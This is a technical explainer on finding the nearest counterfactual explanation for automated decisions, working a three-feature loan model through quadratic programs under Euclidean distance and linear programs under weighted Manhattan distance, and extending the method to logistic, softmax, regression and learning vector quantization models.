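# Computing the nearest counterfactual explanation: quadratic programs for Euclidean distance and linear programs for weighted Manhattan distance

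## What a counterfactual explanation is and how the search for one becomes an optimisation problem

A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision describes changes to a person's data that would have led to a different decision. In the usual example, a bank uses a statistical model to assess a loan application, refuses it, and tells the applicant that it would have approved the loan if her income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. This explanation does not describe how the model works, so it would read the same whether the model had three parameters or three million.

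The loan example comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, credits earlier work by David Martens and Foster Provost, who in 2013 looked for the words whose removal would change how a program classified a web page. Wachter and colleagues turned the idea into a general method for models that take numbers as input.

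Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation roughly as a statement that the model returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another score if those variables had taken other values and everything else had stayed the same. Call the applicant's data the original input x, a list of d numbers, one for each feature. A counterfactual x' is any point that receives the requested prediction, and the explanation gives the change δ = x' − x. There are usually many counterfactuals (an income of £45,000 or £60,000 would do), so Wachter and colleagues add that an ideal explanation uses the nearest counterfactual, the one that alters the values as little as possible.

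"Everything else held constant" is a strong condition. If an applicant raises her income by changing employers, her years in the job go back to zero, and her new application may fail if the model also counts them. Russell concedes that this notion of a counterfactual is much looser than the one in the literature on causation. Wachter and colleagues defend the looser notion because an accurate causal model is hard to build and harder to explain to a lay person, and many uses of the explanation do not need one.

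Wachter and colleagues intend the explanation to help someone understand a decision, contest it, or change her situation so that the next decision goes the other way. Contesting a decision requires the least. If the applicant really earns £45,000 and the bank's file lists £30,000, the explanation shows her where the error is without any theory of what causes income. Changing the outcome requires much more, because the applicant must be able to make the change and the bank must still be using the same model when she returns. Because the model may change, they suggest that a lender could promise by contract to honour the terms of the explanation for a fixed period. They also accept that several different counterfactuals may help more than the nearest one alone, since the nearest may require a change she cannot make.

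The law has moved closer to this kind of explanation since 2017, when Wachter and colleagues argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, contained no binding right to an explanation. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on an Austrian case in which a mobile phone operator had refused a customer because of an automated credit assessment. According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer is entitled to an explanation that lets him or her understand and challenge the decision. The Society for Computers and Law's article *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result. That would effectively be a counterfactual explanation, though "could be appropriate"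 falls short of a duty to provide one.

### A loan model with three features

An invented loan model illustrates the search. The model multiplies each of three features by a coefficient, then adds the results and a constant b = −1.4. The score is therefore w·x + b, where x is the list of features and w is the list of coefficients. The bank grants the loan when w·x + b ≥ 0.

| Feature | Applicant's value (x) | Coefficient (w) | Contribution to the score |
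|---|---|---|---|
| Income, thousand euros a year | 30 | 0.04 | +1.2 |
| Debt, thousand euros | 12 | −0.10 | −1.2 |
| Years in the job | 2 | 0.20 | +0.4 |

The contributions add up to 0.4, the constant takes off 1.4, and the score is −1. The application fails. To succeed, the change must add at least 1 to the score:

0.04 δ₁ − 0.10 δ₂ + 0.20 δ₃ ≥ 1

The points where the score is exactly zero form the decision boundary, where the prediction switches. With three features and a score of this form, the boundary is a flat plane.

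Many changes meet the condition. The applicant could earn 15 thousand euros more and owe 4 thousand less (0.6 + 0.4 = 1), or she could stay in her job for another five years with the same income and debt (5 × 0.20 = 1). Which change is smaller depends on how we measure the size of a change, and someone has to choose that measure because it is not part of the model.

### Two distances

The Euclidean distance, also called the L2 distance, is the ordinary straight-line distance:

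d₂(x, x') = √( Σ_j (x'_j − x_j)² )

Minimising the Euclidean distance gives the same counterfactual as minimising its square, because the smaller of two distances also has the smaller square. The square is easier to handle, so most formulations use it.

The weighted Manhattan distance, or weighted L1 distance, adds up the absolute changes, each multiplied by a positive feature weight α_j:

d₁(x, x') = Σ_j α_j · |x'_j − x_j|

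The usual weight is the inverse of the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which Wachter and colleagues proposed so that a change counts relative to how much the feature normally varies:

α_j = 1 / MAD_j, where MAD_j = median over the data of | x_j − median(x_j) |

Suppose five past applicants had incomes of 20, 25, 40, 55 and 90 thousand euros. The median is 40, and the distances from it are 20, 15, 0, 15 and 50. The median of those distances is 15, so the MAD of income is 15. For the loan model, assume MADs of 15 for income, 4 for debt and 2 for years in the job. A change of 15 thousand euros in income then counts as much as a change of two years in the job.

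Under the weighted Manhattan distance, the change to more income and less debt is smaller, at 15/15 + 4/4 = 2, than the change to five more years in the job, at 5/2 = 2.5. Under the Euclidean distance on the raw numbers, the order reverses, with √(225 + 16) ≈ 15.5 for the first change and 5 for the second. Neither candidate is the nearest counterfactual under either distance, but their order still depends on which distance is used, and the data don't determine how many euros a year in the job is worth. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) treats the definition of distance as a key challenge for counterfactual explanations because the features' numerical scales do not map onto one another in any meaningful way.

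### The penalty form

With a distance in hand, the search can begin. Wachter and colleagues look for the x' that minimises a single expression:

λ · (f(x') − y')² + d(x, x')

Here f(x') is the model's score at x', y' is the requested score, and λ is a positive number called the penalty weight. The whole expression is called the objective, the quantity to minimise. Its first part, the prediction loss, is zero when the model returns the requested score. Its second part grows as x' moves away from x, the applicant's data. When λ is small, the objective is smallest near x, where the model still refuses her. The search therefore repeats the minimisation with larger values of λ until the score is close enough to the target.

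They solve the problem with Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks. It repeatedly steps downhill using the gradient, the vector of the objective's slopes in each feature. It can settle in a local minimum that is not the lowest point, so they start it from several random points and keep the best result.

(The notation varies, and it can trip up a reader who goes from one paper to the next. Artelt and Hammer (2019), in *On the computation of counterfactual explanations*, put the weight on the distance and call it C, so that their C has to fall where λ has to rise.)

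How large must λ become? For the loan model there is an exact answer. Take the squared Euclidean distance and a target score of 0, and set the derivative of the objective to zero. At the minimum the score turns out to be

−1 / (1 + λ‖w‖²), with ‖w‖² = 0.04² + 0.10² + 0.20² = 0.0516

The score is about −0.16 at λ = 100, −0.019 at 1,000 and −0.0019 at 10,000. The applicant gets closer to the boundary but never reaches it, so at every finite λ the "counterfactual" is still a refusal. One can instead aim slightly past the boundary. With a target score of 0.1, the prediction flips at a λ of about 194, but any larger λ moves the applicant further than necessary.

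### The constrained form

The alternative is to leave the prediction out of the objective and impose it as a condition:

minimise d(x, x') subject to f(x') = c

where c is the requested output. A condition of this kind is a constraint. A point that meets all the constraints is feasible, and the feasible points together make up the feasible set. In the loan model the constraint is w·x' + b ≥ 0, and the feasible set is everything on the granting side of the plane, the plane included. There is no λ to tune. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, state the problem in terms of the change δ, minimising its cost subject to the requested prediction at the changed point, and they describe this basic version as still very popular in practice.

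Russell, a co-author of the 2017 paper, argued for the constrained form two years later and gave three reasons against the penalty. First, the counterfactual must produce the promised prediction to within a very tight tolerance, which requires a large λ, and a large λ makes the computation unstable. Second, the objective becomes a deep, narrow valley around the decision boundary. Third, with the weighted Manhattan distance, the minimum lies at a point where the gradient jumps.

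In the loan model, the first two are connected because reducing the shortfall in the score makes the objective harder to minimise. The objective curves 1 + λ‖w‖² times as sharply across the boundary, in the direction of w, as it does along it. The penalty shrinks the shortfall by the same factor, so reducing the shortfall to a five-hundredth of its original size creates a valley that curves about five hundred times as sharply across as along. A plain gradient method must then take steps short enough for the steep walls, so from a random starting point it moves slowly along the valley floor.

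The gradient jumps because each absolute value |δ_j| has a kink at zero, where its slope switches from −1 to +1. A sparse explanation changes only a few features, so δ_j is at this kink for all the others. A gradient method tends to step back and forth across a kink without landing on it. It may therefore suggest reducing debt by three euros and increasing tenure by half a day when the correct explanation changes neither.

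The penalty form can still work on a model like the bank's. Russell notes that for linear classifiers like this one, whose score is a weighted sum of the features, Wachter and colleagues' objective has no misleading local minima at any λ. His complaint is about numerical trouble, which an experienced programmer can reduce with a better solver and a careful schedule for λ. But there is little reason to do this when the constrained problem can be solved exactly.

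The penalty form still has the large advantage of working with many kinds of model. Gradient-based search needs only a model whose output changes smoothly enough to have a gradient. Wachter and colleagues used it on neural networks with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, whose decision boundaries no one could write down as a short list of constraints. Artelt and Hammer point out that the penalty objective can be used with any model, since gradient-free search methods are available where there is no gradient. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney report that gradient-based penalty methods remain extremely popular, but that existing methods usually find a feasible answer with no guarantee that it is the best one. If the search stops at a counterfactual that is not the nearest, the applicant may be told that she needs another £20,000 a year when £15,000 would have been enough.

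### Why a convex problem has no false minima

Convexity provides the guarantee that gradient searches lack. A set is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a disc but not a crescent. A function is convex if the straight segment between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. The graph is then bowl-shaped, possibly with flat stretches or kinks. A convex problem is one of minimising a convex function over a convex feasible set.

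Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, give a short proof that such a problem has no false minima. Suppose a search has stopped at a feasible point that is better than everything near it, and suppose that a still better feasible point exists somewhere far off. Draw the segment from the first point to the second. The feasible set is convex, so every point on the segment is feasible. The objective is convex, so at a fraction θ of the way along, its value is at most

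(1 − θ) · (value at the first point) + θ · (value at the second point)

which is lower than the value at the first point for any θ above zero. Now make θ tiny. There is a better feasible point right next to the place where the search stopped, and that contradicts the first supposition. So whatever is best in its own neighbourhood is best overall. For problems that are not convex, Boyd and Vandenberghe note, a local search gives no information about how far its answer is from the true optimum.

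Two kinds of convex problem matter here. A linear program (LP) minimises a weighted sum of the variables, subject to linear equalities and inequalities. A convex quadratic program (QP) has the same kind of constraints, but the function it minimises may also contain squares and products of the variables, as long as it is still convex. Reliable software for both has existed for decades, and the simplex algorithm for linear programs dates from 1947.

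### The margin ε

Many loan models grant the request only when the score is strictly above zero, and this strict inequality can leave the optimisation problem without a solution. For any counterfactual with a score of 0.01, there is a nearer one with a score of 0.001, a nearer one still with a score of 0.0001, and so on. The distances shrink towards a limit that no permitted point attains. Boyd and Vandenberghe give a simpler example of this in the function 1/x, which gets arbitrarily close to zero over the positive numbers but never reaches it.

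The remedy is to replace "score > 0" with "score ≥ ε", where the margin ε is a small positive number. The feasible set then includes its own edge, and a nearest point exists. The price is a counterfactual very slightly further away than strictly necessary. Artelt and Hammer found that in practice they could often drop the margin and simply write ≥ for >, perhaps because computer arithmetic rounds at that scale anyway. The bank in the example grants the loan at a score of exactly zero, so ε can be ignored there, and the applicant's problem is

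minimise d(x, x + δ) subject to 0.04 δ₁ − 0.10 δ₂ + 0.20 δ₃ ≥ 1

The constraint is linear. Artelt and Hammer show that, for models of this type, the problem is a convex quadratic program under the Euclidean distance. Under the weighted Manhattan distance, it becomes a linear program once the absolute values are rewritten.

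## Which models turn the requested prediction into linear constraints

The bank's model gives a single linear inequality because its decision depends only on the sign of the score w·x + b. Linear support vector machines, linear discriminant analysis, the perceptron and logistic regression find w and b differently, but after training they all use the sign of this score to assign one of two classes.

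Artelt and Hammer write the condition for both classes in one line. They label the classes +1 and −1, so a point x' receives the requested label y' exactly when the label and the score have the same sign:

y' · (w·x' + b) > 0

For the refused applicant, y' is +1 and the score must be positive. If an approved customer wants to know how close she came to a refusal, y' is −1 and the score must be negative. Everything except x' is a number that the bank can read off its trained model. An outsider who can only submit applications and see the answers does not have these numbers, so she must use a search that treats the model as a black box.

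For a support vector machine, a natural choice for the margin ε is 1. If a plane can separate the two classes, training scales w and b so that the data points nearest the plane score +1 or −1. Salazar, Denton and Salleb-Aouissi (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Support Vector Machine Models*, therefore require the counterfactual to score at least 1 on its new side. It then lies at least 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, so no smaller disturbance can flip the label back. This margin also makes the required change larger. If the loan model were a support vector machine, the applicant's score would have to rise from −1 to +1 instead of to 0, which would double the change she needs.

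### Logistic regression at any threshold

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability. Suppose the bank reads this as the probability that the applicant will repay, and grants the loan when it is at least t. The condition looks curved, but two steps of algebra straighten it:

1 / (1 + e^−(w·x' + b)) ≥ t

e^−(w·x' + b) ≤ (1 − t) / t

w·x' + b ≥ ln( t / (1 − t) )

The right-hand side, called the log-odds of t, is a constant, so the constraint is the same as before with b replaced by b − ln(t/(1 − t)). At t = 0.5 the log-odds are zero and b doesn't change. Artelt and Hammer work out only this case.

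Lenders have reason to pick thresholds other than 0.5. A lower threshold typically means fewer false negatives (here, refusals of people who would have repaid) and more false positives (loans to people who default), and 0.5 is not clearly the best compromise (*Mathematics of Data Science*, 2026).

The applicant's score of −1 corresponds to a probability of about 27%. At t = 0.8 the required score is the log-odds of 0.8, about 1.39, so her score must rise by 2.39 instead of 1. The new boundary is parallel to the old one, so under either distance the nearest counterfactual changes the same features as before, in the same proportions, but by 2.39 times as much. At t = 0.2 the required score is about −1.39, so she already has the loan.

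### Several classes

Softmax regression extends logistic regression to more than two classes. It computes a separate score s_k = w_k·x + b_k for each class k, and turns the scores into probabilities by

p_k = e^(s_k) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … )

The model predicts the class with the highest probability. All the probabilities share the same denominator, and the exponential function is increasing, so the class with the highest probability is also the class with the highest score. To make class i win, its score must beat the score of every rival j:

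(w_j − w_i)·x' + (b_j − b_i) < 0 for every j other than i

The requested prediction gives one linear inequality for each rival class, so a model with ten classes has nine inequalities. The feasible set is the convex, flat-sided region where all of them hold.

The requested class must score at least as high as every other class, not just the one the model currently predicts. Suppose the bank adds a third outcome, in which a loan officer reviews the application. Let refusal always score 0, let approval score w·x + b as before, and let review have half the coefficients of approval and a constant of −0.5. The applicant's scores are then 0 for refusal, −0.3 for review and −1 for approval. If she raises her approval score by 1, it equals the refusal score, but her review score rises to 0.2 and the application goes to the loan officer. She needs a rise of 1.4 to be approved. A program with only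 the first inequality, which compares approval with refusal, would return a change too small to get her the loan.

The constraints stop being linear if the bank also sets a minimum probability for one of several classes. Dividing the formula for p_i through by its numerator shows that p_i ≥ t means

1 + Σ_j e^(s_j − s_i) ≤ 1/t, where j runs over the rivals

With one rival class, the constraint contains a single exponential, and taking logarithms gives the linear constraint of logistic regression. With two or more, the sum of exponentials remains and the boundary is curved. The problem is still convex, because −ln p_i is a convex function of x'. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2023), in *Inverse classification with logistic and softmax classifiers*, use this fact to solve a penalty form that adds −ln p_i to the squared Euclidean distance. Their method takes between a few milliseconds and about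 a second, even with very many features and classes. They also warn against replacing the logarithm with the probability itself, because the objective then has local minima, apparently including one right beside the original input, where a search would stop before making a useful change.

### Models that predict a number

A regression model predicts a quantity instead of a class, and few people need a quantity to come out exactly. Artelt and Hammer therefore allow a tolerance around the requested value y'. (They call the tolerance ε, the letter that already stands for the margin, so call it τ instead.) For linear regression the prediction is the score w·x' + b itself, and the condition |w·x' + b − y'| ≤ τ splits into two linear inequalities:

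w·x' + b − y' ≤ τ

−(w·x' + b − y') ≤ τ

The feasible set is a slab between two parallel planes. The nearest counterfactual always lies on the face closer to the original input, so its prediction differs from the requested value by the full tolerance. A customer who asks what would raise her credit limit from 6 to 10 thousand euros, with a tolerance of 0.5 thousand, will learn what would raise it to 9.5 thousand. If she would accept 10 thousand or more, it is better to drop the upper inequality and set τ to zero in the lower one.

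Two other regression models need more care. Poisson regression, which people use for counts such as the number of late payments, predicts e^(w·x + b). Exponential regression, which suits waiting times, predicts −1/(w·x + b), where the score has to be negative for the prediction to make sense. Artelt and Hammer undo the outer function first and then add the tolerance. This keeps the constraints linear, but the tolerance no longer applies to the prediction. They describe it as the largest tolerated deviation from the requested prediction in all three models, which is true only of linear regression. For Poisson regression it limits the deviation in the logarithm:

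| w·x' + b − ln y' | ≤ τ, which means y'·e^(−τ) ≤ prediction ≤ y'·e^τ

So the tolerance is a ratio, and a τ of 0.1 allows predictions from about 10% below the request to about 11% above it. For exponential regression, the tolerance limits the deviation in the reciprocal:

| w·x' + b + 1/y' | ≤ τ, which means | 1/prediction − 1/y' | ≤ τ

If the prediction is in months, τ is in "per month". Someone who requests a value of 10 and types in a tolerance of 0.5, meaning 9.5 to 10.5, gets something very different from each model:

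| Model | Predictions that τ = 0.5 allows | Correct limits on the score w·x' + b for 9.5 to 10.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 9.5 to 10.5 | 9.5 to 10.5 |
| Poisson regression | 6.1 to 16.5 | ln 9.5 to ln 10.5 (2.251 to 2.351) |
| Exponential regression | 1.7 upwards without limit, and some negative values | −1/9.5 to −1/10.5 (−0.1053 to −0.0952) |

With exponential regression, the allowed range for the reciprocal includes zero once τ reaches 1/y', which is 0.1 here. A waiting time of a thousand months would then count as close enough to ten.

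The last column of the table gives the remedy. The user chooses the lowest and highest acceptable predictions in the original units, and the program converts each into a limit on the score. This works for any model that passes a weighted sum through an increasing function, since a range of predictions then corresponds to a range of scores. The constraints are still just two linear inequalities.

### Learning vector quantization

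Training a learning vector quantization (LVQ) model places a few labelled points, called prototypes, among the data. The model then gives each new point the label of the nearest prototype. This rule leads to linear constraints, though this is less obvious because the rule contains no weighted sum.

The model measures the squared distance between a point x and a prototype p by

(x − p)ᵀ Ω (x − p)

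where Ω is a symmetric matrix that sets how much each feature, and each pair of features, counts. (The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, so that the product is a single number.) In generalized LVQ (GLVQ), Ω is the identity matrix and the formula gives the ordinary squared Euclidean distance. As Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, explain, the Euclidean distance often suits the classification problem badly because some features matter more than others. Generalized matrix LVQ (GMLVQ) therefore learns Ω from the data along with the prototypes. This distance belongs to the model. The distance that measures the size of the change from x to x' is a separate choice, and the two need not match.

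Let p_i be a prototype with the requested label and p_j a prototype with some other label. The counterfactual must be closer to p_i:

(x' − p_i)ᵀ Ω (x' − p_i) < (x' − p_j)ᵀ Ω (x' − p_j)

Multiply out both sides:

x'ᵀΩx' − 2 p_iᵀΩx' + p_iᵀΩp_i < x'ᵀΩx' − 2 p_jᵀΩx' + p_jᵀΩp_j

The only quadratic term in x' is x'ᵀΩx'. It appears on both sides and cancels, because both prototypes use the same Ω. (If each prototype had its own matrix, the terms would not cancel and the boundary would be curved.) Collect what remains on the left and divide by 2:

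q·x' + r < 0, with q = Ω(p_j − p_i) and r = ½ (p_iᵀΩp_i − p_jᵀΩp_j)

Artelt and Hammer (2019) give this result in *Efficient computation of counterfactual explanations of LVQ models*. Their survey of the same year mistakenly introduces an extra factor of ½ in the last steps of the derivation, giving q = ½Ω(p_j − p_i) with the same r as above. The conference version of the LVQ paper (Artelt and Hammer, 2020) repeats this error.

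The error is easy to miss, but it makes the counterfactual wrong. Take a model with income as its only feature, a "refuse" prototype at 20 thousand euros and a "grant" prototype at 60. The boundary must be halfway between them, at 40. With the correct q, the constraint for a loan is −40x' + 1600 < 0, or x' > 40. With the extra half, it is −20x' + 1600 < 0, or x' > 80, so a refused applicant's counterfactual would require twice the income she needs. Even the "grant" prototype would violate this constraint. In the other direction, the faulty constraint for a refusal is x' < 80. An approved customer who earns 70 already satisfies it, so the program would return no change.

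Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, derive the correct constant geometrically. Under the Euclidean distance, the points equidistant from two given points form a plane perpendicular to the line between them. The plane passes through the midpoint, which fixes the constant.

For these models, section 3.6.1 of the survey also mistakenly pairs the Euclidean distance with a linear program and the weighted Manhattan distance with a quadratic one. The pairing is correct everywhere else in the survey.

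### One program for each prototype

A model usually has several prototypes with the requested label. Each of them governs its own convex region, but the regions together need not be convex: two prototypes for "grant" may lie on opposite sides of a prototype for "refuse". No single linear or quadratic program can search such a set. Artelt and Hammer's algorithm searches the regions one at a time:

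1. Take a prototype p_i with the requested label.
2. Find the point closest to x that satisfies q·x' + r + ε ≤ 0 for every prototype p_j with a different label.
3. Do the same for each of the other prototypes with the requested label.
4. Keep the answer that is closest to x.

The algorithm finds the true optimum. Any point with the requested label has some nearest prototype with that label, so it is feasible in that prototype's program. Conversely, a point that is feasible in the program for p_i is closer to p_i than to any prototype with a different label, so it has the requested label. The program doesn't need to compare p_i with other prototypes of its own class, since the label would be the same whichever of them was nearest. Each program has at least one feasible point, p_i itself, provided that ε is small. The programs are independent, so a computer can solve them in parallel.

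The problem takes little computation when there are few prototypes. For example, a model with ten classes and three prototypes per class needs three programs with 27 inequalities each.

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier can require many programs. It keeps all the training points and predicts the majority label among the k points closest to the new one. With k = 1 it behaves like an LVQ model in which every training point is a prototype, so 500 training points with the requested label require 500 programs. With k = 3, Barceló and colleagues' description of the regions gives one program for each choice of two points with the requested label and one point with the other label to leave out of the comparison, or about 62 million programs for 500 points of each label. They show that, for any fixed k, the computing time under the Euclidean distance grows only polynomially with the number of training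 points, but that under standard assumptions no algorithm can avoid the steep growth in k.

Whether the constraints are linear also depends on the distance the classifier uses. If it finds neighbours by Manhattan distance, the points equally far from two given points do not form a plane, so the constraints are not linear. If Manhattan distance also measures the change, deciding whether a counterfactual exists within a given distance is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. An LVQ model that uses Euclidean distance does give linear constraints, and one can minimise the weighted Manhattan distance over them with ordinary linear programs.

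### Comparison with black-box search

Artelt and Hammer tested the algorithm on three public data sets: breast cancer diagnoses, handwritten digits, and house prices in Ames, Iowa, which they split into prices above and below 160,000 dollars. They trained models with 3 prototypes per class, used 4-fold cross-validation (training on three quarters of the data and testing on the rest, once for each quarter), and measured change by Manhattan distance.

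For comparison they ran two searches that need no gradients and no access to the inside of the model. Downhill-Simplex, also called Nelder-Mead, moves a small cluster of trial points towards lower values of the objective. CMA-ES is an evolutionary algorithm that draws random candidates and shifts the next draw towards the best of them. The mean distances from the original input to the counterfactual were as follows:

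| Model and data set | Downhill-Simplex | CMA-ES | Linear programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ, breast cancer | 3.26 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| GLVQ, digits | 6.51 | 6.53 | 3.99 |
| GLVQ, house prices | 3.81 | 3.85 | 3.32 |
| GMLVQ, breast cancer | 2.71 | 6.49 | 2.46 |
| GMLVQ, digits | 21.34 | 11.63 | 4.40 |
| GMLVQ, house prices | 5.06 | 8.63 | 3.78 |

The linear programs proposed the smallest changes in every row of the results because they find the nearest counterfactual by construction. On the breast cancer data with GLVQ, the black-box searches proposed changes about two thirds larger than necessary, and on the digits with GMLVQ, the change from Downhill-Simplex was nearly five times as large as necessary. Artelt and Hammer's method was also between 1.5 and 158 times as fast as the black-box searches. Those searches sometimes found no counterfactual, in 5% to 60% of cases, but only on models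 with a separate matrix for each prototype, where the constraints are not linear.

This is an early result on small models. Artelt and Hammer report only a range for the speed-up, not the running times, and do not report how much the distances varied. The black-box searches minimised the penalty form, in which a poorly chosen penalty weight can by itself lengthen the distance, so some of the gap may come from the objective rather than the search.

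For two of the data sets, the distances are measured after principal component analysis (PCA) rather than on the original features. PCA replaces the features with a smaller number of weighted sums, called components, that capture most of the variation. Artelt and Hammer reduced the breast cancer data to 5 components and the digits to 10. Changing one component generally changes all the original features, so a counterfactual that changes only a few components may still alter every measurement in the patient's file. They used PCA because a tiny disturbance to the original features was already enough to change the class, which makes for an unhelpful explanation.

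PCA would matter less under the Euclidean distance. Without rescaling, PCA only rotates the axes and drops some directions. Rotation preserves Euclidean distances, and the nearest counterfactual never differs from the original input in a direction that the model ignores. The Manhattan distance depends on the axes, so rotating them changes which point is nearest.

There is a way to keep PCA in the model and still measure change in the original features. PCA is an affine map, meaning that it only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds constants. If the model works on u = A(x − m), where A holds the component weights and m the feature means, a constraint q·u' + r < 0 becomes

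(Aᵀq)·x' + (r − q·Am) < 0

which is linear in x'. Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, point out that a program can absorb PCA in this way, and the same substitution takes care of features that the bank has standardised. It does not work for a non-linear transformation. If the bank's model uses the ratio of debt to income, the constraint is linear in the ratio but not in the two amounts that the applicant can change.

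Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues later made a similar comparison without PCA. They studied LVQ models that leave a point unclassified when a measure of certainty is too low, and looked for the smallest change that would get such a point classified. One of their certainty measures is the difference between the squared distances to two prototypes, divided by a constant, so the quadratic terms cancel as before and linear programs suffice. On breast cancer data with 30 features, the linear programs changed about 4 features on average and Nelder-Mead changed 27 or 28.

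They then added random noise to 30% of the features and checked whether the explanations of the resulting refusals included the noisy features. The linear programs' explanations included between 45% and 72% of them, depending on the data set. Nelder-Mead's included all of them, but only because it changes almost every feature. The linear programs missed some because they minimize the size of the change, and correcting only part of the noise is often enough.

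## Euclidean distance: the quadratic program and its solution

The nearest counterfactual is the point closest to the applicant's data that satisfies the linear constraints for the requested prediction. Finding it under the Euclidean distance means solving a quadratic program. For a model with a single constraint, like the bank's, a short formula gives the solution.

### The objective

The derivation starts from the squared distance, which leads to the same counterfactual. Multiplying it out gives

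‖x' − x‖² = (x' − x)·(x' − x) = x'·x' − 2 x·x' + x·x

The last term contains only the applicant's own data. It is 30² + 12² + 2² = 1,048 whatever x' is, so dropping it lowers the value of every candidate by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. Halving what remains also leaves the order unchanged, and Artelt and Hammer arrive at

minimise ½ x'·x' − x·x' subject to the linear constraints

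This function is strictly convex: the straight segment between any two points on its graph runs strictly above the graph in between, so the bowl has no flat stretches. As a result, there is only one nearest counterfactual. Suppose there were two, u and v, both at the smallest distance D from x. Their midpoint m also meets the constraints, because the feasible set is convex, and a little algebra gives

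‖m − x‖² = D² − ¼ ‖u − v‖²

The midpoint is nearer than either of them, which contradicts the assumption that D was the smallest distance. So the quadratic program has exactly one solution if at least one point meets the constraints.

The guarantee of a unique solution applies to each program separately. A learning vector quantization model needs one program for each prototype, so an applicant may be equally far from two "grant" regions and have a nearest counterfactual in each.

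### One constraint

It is easier to work with the change δ than with x'. Let r be the missing score, meaning the required score minus the current one. The refused applicant has a score of −1 and needs 0, so r = 1. The problem is

minimise ½ δ·δ subject to w·δ ≥ r

A standard way to solve it is to introduce a Lagrange multiplier, a number μ that acts as a price on the constraint, and to look for the minimum of

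½ δ·δ − μ (w·δ − r)

Setting the derivative with respect to δ to zero gives δ = μw. The best change gains exactly r and no more, since shrinking a change that overshoots would shorten it and still leave enough score. So w·δ = μ‖w‖² = r, which fixes μ at r/‖w‖². The solution is

δ = r · w / ‖w‖², at a distance of r / ‖w‖

Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, give this derivation in full for a model with ‖w‖ = 1 and no constant b. Their result, x' = x − (w·x)w, is the same formula with r = −w·x.

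The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality confirms the answer without calculus. It states that w·δ is at most ‖w‖‖δ‖, so one unit of Euclidean distance can raise the score by at most ‖w‖. Any change that raises the score by r must therefore have a length of at least r/‖w‖, and the solution has exactly this length. In *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for every norm (any distance that behaves like a length): the distance to the counterfactual is the missing score divided by the most that one unit of distance can raise the score. This maximum increase is the dual norm of w, which for Euclidean distance is ‖w‖ itself.

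For the loan model ‖w‖² = 0.0516, so

δ = (0.04, −0.10, 0.20) / 0.0516 ≈ (0.78, −1.94, 3.88)

and the distance is 1/√0.0516 ≈ 4.40. The explanation tells the applicant that she would have received the loan with about 780 euros more income, 1,940 euros less debt and nearly four more years in her job. This beats the change to five more years in the job and nothing else, which has a Euclidean distance of 5.

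### Why every feature changes

The coefficient vector w is perpendicular to the decision boundary, because any two points p and p' on the boundary have the same score, so w·(p − p') = 0. Since δ is a multiple of w, the nearest counterfactual is the foot of the perpendicular from x to the boundary, also called the projection of x onto the boundary.

*Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) proves that the line from an input to its closest counterfactual also meets a smooth curved boundary at a right angle. A sphere growing around x first touches the boundary at the closest counterfactual. The sphere and the boundary share a tangent plane there, and the sphere's radius is perpendicular to that plane. With a curved boundary, though, this isn't enough to find where the sphere will touch.

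(Some authors call the distance from x to the boundary the geometric margin, as *Generalizability vs. Counterfactual Explainability Trade-Off* (2025) does. It has nothing to do with the margin ε.)

Because δ is a multiple of w, every feature with a non-zero coefficient changes in proportion to its coefficient. The coefficient for years in the job is five times that for income, so the explanation adds five times as many years as thousands of euros. The proportions are the same for everyone, so a refused applicant with a score of −0.5 would get the same explanation with each number halved. This regularity reveals information about the model, and Otto and colleagues show that a single Euclidean counterfactual is enough to work out where the boundary lies.

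The features contribute even more unequally to the score. Feature j adds w_j δ_j = r · w_j²/‖w‖², so its share is proportional to the square of its coefficient. Years in the job supply 78% of the missing score, debt 19% and income 3%.

These shares depend on the units. Suppose the bank divides every feature by its MAD (15 for income, 4 for debt and 2 for years in the job). The score must stay the same, so each coefficient has to be multiplied by the same number:

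w̃ = (0.04 × 15, −0.10 × 4, 0.20 × 2) = (0.6, −0.4, 0.4), with ‖w̃‖² = 0.68

The projection formula now gives a change of (0.88, −0.59, 0.59) in MADs. Multiplying by the MADs returns it to the original units:

| Feature | Change, raw numbers | Score gained | Change, features divided by MAD | Score gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, thousand euros a year | +0.78 | 0.031 | +13.24 | 0.529 |
| Debt, thousand euros | −1.94 | 0.194 | −2.35 | 0.235 |
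| Years in the job | +3.88 | 0.775 | +1.18 | 0.235 |

The model and the applicant are the same in both cases, but the second explanation requires 17 times as much extra income and less than a third of the extra years. Each explanation is also poor by the other's standard, since the second has a length of 13.5 in raw numbers, against 4.40 for the first, and the first has a length of 2.00 in MADs, against 1.21 for the second.

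### The penalty form reaches the same line

The projection formula also makes clear what the penalty form does on a linear model. Let C be the weight on the squared distance, with the prediction loss left unweighted. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, derive the minimum as

δ = r (wwᵀ + C·I)⁻¹ w

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying w by the matrix in brackets gives (‖w‖² + C)w, so the formula simplifies to

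δ = r · w / (‖w‖² + C)

The penalty form's solution stops short of the boundary, but it lies in the direction of the projection for every C and converges to the projection as C goes to zero.

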